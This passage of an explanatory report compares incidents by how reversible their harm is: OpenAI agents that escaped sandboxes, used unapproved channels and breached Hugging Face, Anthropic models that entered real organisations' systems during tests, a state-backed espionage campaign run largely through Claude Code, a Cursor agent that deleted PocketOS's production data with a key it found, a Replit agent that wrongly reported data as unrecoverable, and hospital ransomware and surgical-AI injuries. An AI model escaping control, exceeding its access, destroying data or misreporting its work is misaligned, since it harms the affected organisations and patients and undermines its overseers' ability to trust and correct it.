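On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic announced that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator had left the test systems connected to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to get online. The models stole login details, uploaded malware to legitimate code repositories and scanned the internet for insecure systems.

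Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats the two incidents as different kinds of failure. OpenAI's agents got past a boundary that they appear to have recognised, while Anthropic's models seem to have treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's case counts as an escape only in the broad sense that the models acted where their operators did not intend, and they did not have to break through any barrier to do so.

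That difference hardly matters to the organisations whose systems the models entered. They have to replace a stolen password whether the agent that took it broke out of a sandbox or found the sandbox already open. In one respect Anthropic's models may have done more harm, because their malware reached legitimate code repositories, whereas Hugging Face found its published software clean.

Escapes need to be rated separately from the harm they do, because an alarming escape can do almost no direct harm. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, another of its agents escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the California complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped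 in. Apparently no victim had anything to restore, but the escape was still alarming because the agent had got through the improved defences.

### A warning shot or an ordinary security failure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It meant that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also saw the incident as a sign that worse could follow, including an AI system running outside its developer's control.

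Many security specialists think the incident was less exotic than it has been made to sound. Aviv Nahum, head of the firm Above Security, told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought OpenAI's announcement was mainly publicity and secondarily an apology. In contrast, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

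OpenAI's own findings give the sceptics considerable support. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these tests after the attack and has a stake in the results, and a monitor tuned after an incident is likely to perform well on it. But together with the alerts that staff saw and set aside in May and June, the findings suggest that ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack.

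The attack itself was still unusual. Companies have always misconfigured servers and overlooked alerts, but until recently a program under test would not have responded by finding several unknown flaws and organising hundreds of copies of itself to use them, so the same lapses are now much more dangerous. Both readings can therefore be right, one about the cause and the other about what similar mistakes could lead to. People on both sides also have something to gain. OpenAI benefits if the public sees the event as a sign of remarkable technology, and a security firm benefits if people conclude that the remedy is better security.

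Neither reading depends much on whether the damage was permanent. The sceptics object that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and OpenAI fears a worse one. Both concerns would be just as strong if the agents had copied no private data and Hugging Face could therefore have restored everything.

### Inquiries and the California lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face decided not to go to court, ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) reports.

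The security writer Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that also began as an experiment and spread out of control. Hutchins answered that the law is unclear, because it is a crime to hack a website knowingly and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

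In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released", although OpenAI says it was an internal prototype never meant for release. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

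California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. In July, OpenAI had written that it knew of nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. It told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

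Some other allegations concern more sensitive targets than Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. If a court finds that they did, people's private records were actually at risk. Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies on 18 November, over signs that AI agents had entered banks' networks. This claim needs caution because her office did not name the banks, and the investigation does not concern the Hugging Face attack.

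None of these inquiries had led to a publicly known penalty by late November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists California's demands, including court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation by both of the named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost it more than either penalty, because delays can be expensive, as the summer's pauses were.

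## Stolen data, deleted data and halted production in companies

Hugging Face could cancel the keys that OpenAI's agents stole, but it could not take back the data they copied. Security specialists explain this kind of difference with three properties they try to protect. *Confidentiality* means that only people entitled to see the data can see it. *Integrity* means that nobody has wrongly altered or destroyed the data. *Availability* means that people can use the data and systems when they need them. An organisation can lose one of these and keep the others. A spy who copies a customer list, for example, breaches its confidentiality but leaves it accurate and usable.

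### How each property behaves in recovery

In earlier guides on data integrity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recovery could mean rolling data back to a point before someone altered it. In a later NIST guide, *Data Confidentiality*, Fisher, Craft and colleagues (2024) found no equivalent for lost confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee to get back every copy once an unauthorised person has the data. The organisation can only reduce the financial and reputational consequences and try to prevent the next breach.

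| Property | Example of a loss | What recovery can achieve | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An intruder copies patient records | The hospital shuts the intruder out and warns the patients | The intruder still has the records |
| Integrity | An agent overwrites a month of invoices | A sound earlier copy brings the invoices back | Changes made since that copy are missing |
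| Availability | An attack stops a payroll system | The system runs again exactly as before | Staff have already gone without their pay |

A leak can stop mattering even if nobody undoes it, because some information becomes less sensitive over time. A stolen product plan loses most of its value when the product goes on sale, but a diagnosis may stay sensitive for the patient's whole life.

The harm from an outage depends mostly on who needs the system while it is down. If a payroll system stops on a quiet afternoon and restarts that evening, perhaps nobody notices, but the same outage on pay day could make hundreds of people late with their rent.

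### Theft: the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

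Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. According to its full report, the attackers in those cases took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data. They had Claude search one technology company's databases for proprietary information. Anthropic did not name the victims or disclose the amount of data stolen, so outsiders can't judge how severe the thefts were.

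The victims could undo part of the damage by changing their passwords and closing any hidden access the attackers had left behind, provided that they found all of it. That may have been difficult, because Anthropic saw signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams. The victims could not undo the copying of their operational data. An intelligence service steals data to keep it, whereas OpenAI had every reason to delete what its agents had taken from Hugging Face.

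Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. In one example of data collection, Claude worked for two to six hours and its human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If human labour limited the attackers, doing only 10 to 20% of the work would let the same team run five to ten times as many intrusions. But people still approved which data to take, and taking it was the irreversible step.

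The attackers had to check Claude's results because some of the apparent secrets were worthless. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt". It also reports that another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the digital traces that would let others check for the same attackers. Beaumont also thought that existing tools could already do what Anthropic described, according to CyberScoop. A column in SC Media noted that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from victims and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic said it had worked with the authorities, but its report contains no statement from them or from any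 victim. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's claims about what the AI could do. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The break-in at Hugging Face eight months later makes it even more plausible that agents can do most of the work in an intrusion. But neither case confirms what happened in 2025, and the figure of 80 to 90% still comes only from Anthropic. The figure matters little to the victims, since a stolen file is equally hard to recover whether a person or an AI took it.

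### Deletion: PocketOS in April 2026

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. It found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

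The agent used a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete live data. In nine seconds, a single command deleted the volume that held both the production database and its backups. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident.

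PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows the announcement dated Monday, probably because of a time zone difference. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about two days. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up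 their own backups. The agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. He writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane has confirmed the recovery, but the claim that it was complete comes from Railway.

Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. That figure leaves out most of the delay. By Crane's account, he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and Cooper had replied that it shouldn't be possible. The copies apparently existed all weekend, so nearly all of the interruption was spent waiting for the right person to look for them.

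Before the data came back, Crane expected to spend weeks matching his payment records to the old database, which lacked his newest customers. Recovering the full database probably made most of that work unnecessary, but someone presumably still had to add the bookings that the rental firms had taken during the weekend.

Jason Lemkin had a similar experience the year before, when Replit's agent wrongly reported that his deleted database could not be recovered. He told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged that claim. In both cases, the first public report described a permanent loss, but the data was recovered within days. A list of irreversible AI failures compiled from such first reports would include failures that were later reversed.

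Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, interviewed Crane in *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. The article warns that an AI's explanation of its actions may be unrelated to what caused them, and recommends relying on the session's logs instead. An agent's statement that data is gone is likewise not evidence that no copy exists.

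Other customers can't count on the help that PocketOS got. In August 2026 someone asked on Railway's help forum for a small business's inventory, orders and payroll to be recovered from just before an accidental overwrite. An automated reply said that the company doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions like this" (*Accidental data overwrite on Postgres*, 2026). The customer's plan did not include backups. Railway may have had no usable copy, or it may have had one and been unwilling to search for it. Crane's post had drawn millions of views, which perhaps helped him. Whether a deletion is reversible can depend on the hosting company's willingness to help as well as on whether a copy exists.

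### Halted production: Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

In the most expensive of these cases, attackers broke into the systems of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in late August 2025. As far as anyone knows, the attack involved no AI. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links it to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of human hackers. The case is still useful here because a stopped factory costs the same whether a person or an AI agent stopped it.

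JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, announced that the company had shut down its own systems to limit the damage. JLR had no evidence at that stage that anyone had stolen customer data. Production had stopped on 1 September, and the stoppage lasted five weeks. On 23 September, JLR extended the pause to 1 October. On 25 September, it reported that it had enough invoicing capacity to start clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers, and that its main parts warehouse was returning to full operation. Its factories in Britain and Slovakia restarted in phases in early October, according to the security news site teiss.

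The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the damage from the Jaguar Land Rover hack at £1.9 billion. *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that the centre's researchers consider it the most economically damaging cyberattack the UK has had. It affected more than 5,000 organisations, and they put it in the third of their five categories. Wells (2025) gives the modelled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and adds that the loss could be higher if the attack reached operational technology, the systems that control machinery.

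Most of the loss came from cars that JLR did not build, according to BusinessCloud. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports that the centre's method also counts the costs of responding to an attack, of rebuilding computer systems and of interrupted work at suppliers. The figure is partly a forecast, because the centre published it in October 2025 and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. But even the bottom of its range is a very large loss, although the stoppage was temporary.

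JLR's shutdown resembles what Cruise's car should have done after hitting the pedestrian. JLR halted production, which it could restart, to limit damage that it might not have been able to undo. This was probably right, since JLR could hardly have known on the first day how far the attackers had got. But the reversible loss was still large. Spread over the five weeks, the £1.9 billion total comes to £380 million a week, though the true weekly figure is lower because some of the costs came after the restart.

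The British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. The loan gives JLR time but doesn't make up for the loss, because JLR has to pay it back. Some suppliers may have been in a worse position than JLR, because a small firm that runs out of money before a stoppage ends doesn't reopen when orders return.

The comparison between JLR and Hugging Face counts against the claim that severity depends mainly on reversibility. Hardly anyone would consider Hugging Face's loss the graver one, even though JLR got its factories running again and Hugging Face can never restore the secrecy of the five customer datasets that OpenAI's agents accessed.

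JLR's loss was irreversible in the strict sense, because the five weeks of production are gone for good and, as far as is publicly known, nobody has paid most of the affected firms back. But almost every failure is irreversible in that sense, so strict irreversibility can't be used to rank them. JLR's stoppage was much worse than a clerk's two-hour wait for a file because it lasted longer and held up more businesses. When patients are waiting for a hospital's computers, a stoppage can also injure people.

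### Backups, detection and who has seen the data

A backup has to be out of reach of whatever might destroy the original. PocketOS's backups shared a volume with its database, so one command removed both, but Railway's copies at another site survived. An agent can still delete a backup at another site if it holds a key that works on both copies. Somebody also has to know that the backup exists and have the authority to restore it. But each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

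Whether a good backup still exists can depend on how soon someone notices the damage. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps the last 30, and an agent begins changing totals in the accounts. If an accountant notices on the third day, the company can restore the last correct copy and re-enter three days of work. If she notices on the fortieth day, every backup contains wrong totals, and the company has to rebuild the accounts from receipts and bank statements. A deletion is usually easier to recover from than this kind of corruption because people notice it sooner.

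Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to the interface that the agent used. The delay would have saved PocketOS's data, because the company noticed the loss within minutes. But it would be too short for an office that closes for the weekend. If an agent deleted a volume at 4 p.m. on Friday, the delay would end at 4 p.m. on Sunday, and staff who discovered the loss on Monday morning would need a separate backup.

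Early detection helps less with theft, because stopping an intruder protects only the data that has not yet been copied. After the data is copied, a fast response mainly gives the victims a chance to change stolen passwords before someone uses them. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the espionage campaign and notified the affected organisations as it went, but by then the attackers already had the data.

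It also matters who has seen the data and whether the company can find out. Without reliable access logs, the company may have to warn every customer listed in an exposed file and pay for the precautions that follow, even if nobody read the file.

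## Patients harmed in two ways: AI-guided surgery and hospital ransomware

Losing its computers for a week can harm a hospital's patients, while for most companies the damage is financial. Hospitals also use AI to guide surgeons, so both a physical-world mistake and a cyber intrusion can injure patients at the same hospital. Comparing those injuries is fairer than comparing a pedestrian's injuries with a carmaker's lost production.

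### Sinus surgery with the TruDi system

The sinuses lie close to the brain, the eyes and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. A surgeon operating through the nose can see little of this, so some surgeons use a navigation system, which shows where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson, sold one called TruDi. In 2021, about three years after TruDi went on sale, Acclarent added machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. This software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The surgeon still moves the instruments, but one who trusts a wrong display can push an instrument into the wrong place.

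Before the change, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving TruDi. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were.

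Some of these injuries are repairable. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, through the nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Surgeons can usually close such a hole, and small leaks often stop without treatment. Bacteria can get in before then, but a patient who avoids infection may have no lasting harm.

Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery. Brain tissue that dies in a stroke doesn't grow back, though other parts of the brain can take over some of its work. One of them, Erin Ralph, had her operation in Texas in June 2022. She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her swelling brain room. More than a year later she was still in therapy, struggling to walk without a brace and to regain the use of her left arm. A court may award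 her damages as compensation, but her recovery depends on how much her brain can relearn.

The same error, a screen showing the instrument in the wrong place, could have caused all four injuries. If so, what lay next to the instrument determined whether the patient was left with a hole that a surgeon could close or with permanent brain damage. A developer can't know in advance which will happen, so it has to plan for the worse outcome when deciding how much to spend on preventing position errors.

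### Why the reports don't give a rate

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Both stroke patients have sued, and Acclarent denies their allegations. One of them alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations.

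Integra has an interest in denying a link, but the FDA also warns that its reports cannot establish blame by themselves. The machine learning that Acclarent described identifies anatomy and plans routes, whereas most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments. A navigation system can show a wrong position for reasons unrelated to machine learning, such as a scan badly aligned with the patient's head. But new software can interfere with older parts of a system, so the AI could still be a cause. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, which makes the two cases weaker evidence about the device than cases from two different surgeons would be.

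The increase from eight reports to at least 100 isn't enough to establish that the risk per operation rose, because the FDA's reports cover only problems, not the total number of operations. Eight reports in about three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year, roughly nine times as many. The risk per operation may not have changed if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, but if they used it only twice as often, reports per operation rose almost fivefold.

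Even if the number of operations were known, the comparison would be uncertain. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident and never hears of others. Doctors may also have become more willing to report problems after the AI features or the lawsuits drew attention to the device. To find out whether the machine learning made surgery more dangerous, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without it and check the system's records of where it placed the instruments.

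The same caution applies to AI devices in general. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of products that use AI. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Many reports lack detail, so the true share could be higher. Some reports may also be wrong. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that the device had missed a rhythm in only one case.

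Recalls provide somewhat better evidence that AI devices reach patients with faults. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Manufacturers of most AI devices can point to an earlier authorised device without AI instead of testing on patients, so some faults will be found only in ordinary use.

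### The attack on London's blood tests

Synnovis, a partnership between two London hospital trusts and the company SYNLAB, runs laboratories that test patients' blood and other samples. On 3 June 2024, a ransomware attack locked its files and affected almost all its computer systems. Doctors could still examine patients and take blood, but they had to wait much longer for many of the results.

The two worst-affected trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed thousands of appointments and planned operations, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) and NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

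| Period | Outpatient appointments postponed | Planned procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Second week (10–16 June) | More than 1,294 | 320 |
| Eighth week (22–28 July) | 1,074 | 52 |
| Sixteenth week (16–22 September) | 6 | 5 |
| Total from 3 June to 22 September | 10,152 | 1,710 |

The National Health Service (NHS) drew these numbers from unvalidated management data, so they are approximate, but they show that procedures recovered much faster than appointments. By the eighth week, the trusts were postponing 84% fewer procedures than in the second, but only about 17% fewer appointments. Synnovis restored its systems in order of clinical priority, and other hospitals helped to keep planned operations and transplants going. This was sensible because a month's delay is usually harmless for a routine check-up but may matter a great deal for an operation.

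The 320 procedures in the second week included 111 cancer treatments. That week, the trusts also diverted 46 organs to other trusts. Patients elsewhere presumably received many of those organs, so the attack may have affected who got a transplant more than how many people got one. But the loss would be permanent for someone who missed an organ and became too ill to wait for another.

The attack also affected people outside London. Hospitals needed more type O blood, which doctors can often give when they have no time to match a patient's blood type. Donations had also fallen that summer, and the NHS issued an alert about a national blood shortage.

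Eight weeks after the attack, blood testing in south-east London was at 67% of normal capacity, and Synnovis had rebuilt or was rebuilding more than 60 core systems, according to NHS England. PublicTechnology's *Synnovis concludes probe into complex NHS cyberattack* (2025) reports that Synnovis had rebuilt more than 75 applications by November 2024 and that none of the affected equipment remains in use. Synnovis (2025) says it had restored access to all its earlier services by late autumn 2024. Availability was therefore fully restored, though this took about five months.

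The attackers had also stolen data, and restoring the systems could not undo the theft. The stolen files were so fragmented that specialists needed more than a year to work out whose data they held. The extent of the theft was still coming to light long after the laboratories had recovered. About two years after the attack, another hospital trust, Mid and South Essex, confirmed that its patients' data had been taken, according to *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026).

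### One death and 170 cases of harm

In June 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The hospital withheld the patient's age and the date of death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

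The hospital examined this patient's care and found that the attack had contributed to the death, though the patient might have died even with a prompt result. Nobody has established that the AI in TruDi contributed to the two strokes. On the public evidence, the link from ransomware to bodily harm is better supported here than the link from AI to surgical injury, although the surgical harm would have been more direct.

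The BBC reports that the Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the Synnovis attack and found that patients' care had suffered in 170 of them. One case involved severe harm, 14 moderate harm and 155 low harm. Under NHS guidance, severe harm can mean a permanent injury or a need for life-saving treatment. Much of the recorded harm was probably temporary. The count depends on staff noticing a harm and linking it to the attack, which is difficult if a late diagnosis affects a patient's health only years later.

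A faulty navigation display endangers the patient being operated on, and the next patient too if nobody notices the fault. The Synnovis ransomware attack involved no physical contact with patients, but it disrupted nearly 12,000 appointments and procedures. Each affected patient's chance of permanent injury was probably very small, but across thousands of people such a risk can still lead to a death.

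### Do hospital attacks raise death rates?

A single death can't show how dangerous such attacks usually are. The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, which examines 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It uses payment records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the hospitals' patient volume fell by 17 to 25%, depending on the type of care, and it recovered within two to three weeks.

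To estimate the effect on deaths, they looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began and so could not easily have gone elsewhere. It would be misleading just to compare these patients with those who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks. A person who stays for a month is more likely to be there on any given day than one who stays for a night, so the patients present on the day of an attack tend to be sicker. McGlave and colleagues therefore made the same comparison, over the same dates, at other hospitals in the same state that were not under attack. They then subtracted one gap from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

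Effect of the attack = (D₁ − D₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

D₁ is the in-hospital death rate among patients present at the attacked hospitals on the day the attack starts, and D₀ is the rate among earlier patients there. C₁ and C₀ are the same two rates at the comparison hospitals. In an invented example, D₁ is 7% and D₀ is 4%, a difference of three percentage points. If C₁ is 6% and C₀ is 4%, two of those three points reflect how ill patients present on a given day usually are, and only the remaining point counts as an effect of the attack.

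The method relies on the assumption that, without an attack, the gap would have been the same at both groups of hospitals. That is plausible, because hospitals can't foresee an attack and no hospital characteristic that McGlave and colleagues measured consistently predicted its timing. They also repeated the analysis with hospitals attacked later as the comparison group, and looked separately at the more disruptive attacks.

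| Patients studied | Rise in deaths in hospital, in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|
| Present when the attack began, compared with other hospitals in the state | 0.77 | 20.7% |
| Present when the attack began, compared with hospitals attacked later | 1.2 | 36.0% |
| Present during one of the 31 most severe attacks | 1.28 to 1.87 | 35.9 to 55.3% |
| Black patients present when the attack began | 2.20 to 2.27 | 61.8 to 73.0% |
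| Admitted in the first week of the attack | 0.43 to 0.54 | 12.6 to 14.5% |

A rise of 0.77 percentage points means about one extra death in hospital for every 130 patients present, and a rise of 1.2 points means one for every 83. The effect was larger in the more disruptive attacks, as one would expect if the loss of care caused the extra deaths. The estimate for patients admitted during the attack is less reliable, because a hospital without working computers may turn some kinds of patient away.

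The first estimate is also statistically uncertain. Its P value is 0.07, which means that if attacks had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The later published version of the study reports a rise of 34 to 38%, close to the higher of the two main estimates in the earlier version, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

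A more serious reason for doubt is that McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. If that measure includes people who died in hospital, as its definition seems to allow, an attack may have brought some deaths forward by only days or weeks. Some dying patients may also have stayed in hospital when they would otherwise have gone home or to a hospice. Or the effect may be real and lasting but too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over 30 days. The study supports the view that attacks kill some patients, but it doesn't show how much longer those patients would have lived.

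SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is an average of 0.6 to 0.9 deaths per attack across the 74 attacks, not counting patients with other insurance or none. A typical attack may therefore kill one patient or nobody, and a hospital could easily miss that death among the others that month. This may be why official confirmation of even one such death came so late.

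### How lost hours become injuries

The harm starts when staff can no longer see information they need, such as a blood result, a scan or a list of a patient's medicines. They switch to paper and telephone calls, which are slower and allow more mistakes. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals' Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack, and that 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. If a patient can wait, the delay wastes her time and worries her. If she has a stroke, a severe infection or heavy bleeding, her condition may become untreatable before the result arrives.

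Technicians can later restore a blood result locked by ransomware, but this doesn't help a patient who needed it during the attack. The harm to that patient is permanent even though the intrusion was reversible, so a rating based on whether the data was recovered would wrongly place the attack among the milder failures.

Backups therefore protect patients only if they shorten the interruption enough. Patients who can't wait need another way to get care, such as paper forms that staff have practised using, a second laboratory, or a neighbouring hospital with spare beds.

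In the American study, neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients, and their own patients did not die more often as a result. The effects were similar in one respect when WannaCry, a ransomware attack, spread across the NHS in England in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but total activity across all trusts did not change significantly.

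Other evidence is less reassuring about neighbouring hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of published cases, cites a study of people who had cardiac arrests outside hospital and went to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The 4.5% could be a single survivor among 22 patients, so it may exaggerate the effect. Both findings can be right, because cardiac arrests are a tiny part of a hospital's work, and a few minutes' delay in a crowded emergency department matters far more to these patients than to most others.

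### What AI could change

There is no evidence that AI ran any of these attacks. The BBC attributes the one on Synnovis to Qilin, a criminal group based in Russia, and the attacks in the American study took place before ChatGPT was released. They are still relevant to AI, as the Jaguar Land Rover attack was, because the danger to patients doesn't depend on who locked the files.

AI could make such interruptions more frequent. Anthropic's model did most of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in 2025, and researchers at New York University have automated large parts of a ransomware attack with OpenAI models that anyone can download. If a shortage of skilled people has been limiting criminal groups, agents could let them attack more hospitals. Another 100 attacks like those of 2016 to 2021 would mean roughly 57 to 91 more deaths among Medicare patients, if the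 American estimate is right and hospitals are no better prepared than they were then.

So far this is an inference from what agents can do elsewhere. Neither the espionage campaign nor the break-in at Hugging Face is known to have interrupted hospital care or the supply of water or power. California alleges that OpenAI's agents entered foreign databases of health information, but that allegation concerns the confidentiality of the records, not doctors' access to them.

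An agent could also interrupt care without working for a criminal. OpenAI's agents crashed an internal software service in July 2026 by overloading it, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to fix a problem with login details. PocketOS's customers could reconstruct car bookings from emails and calendars, but if a similar deletion wiped out a laboratory's blood results, staff would have to repeat the tests, and some patients might not have time for that.

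An agent that took over a utility's office computers would usually need a further step to control the water or power supply, because the machines that control pumps and generators often run on separate networks. However, the utility might shut the supply down itself if it couldn't tell how far the intruder had got, much as Jaguar Land Rover stopped its own factories. A short power cut would leave most customers with little to repair, but it could kill someone who depends on a breathing machine at home and has no spare battery.

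## Can people agree on which agent actions are reversible? A 2026 study

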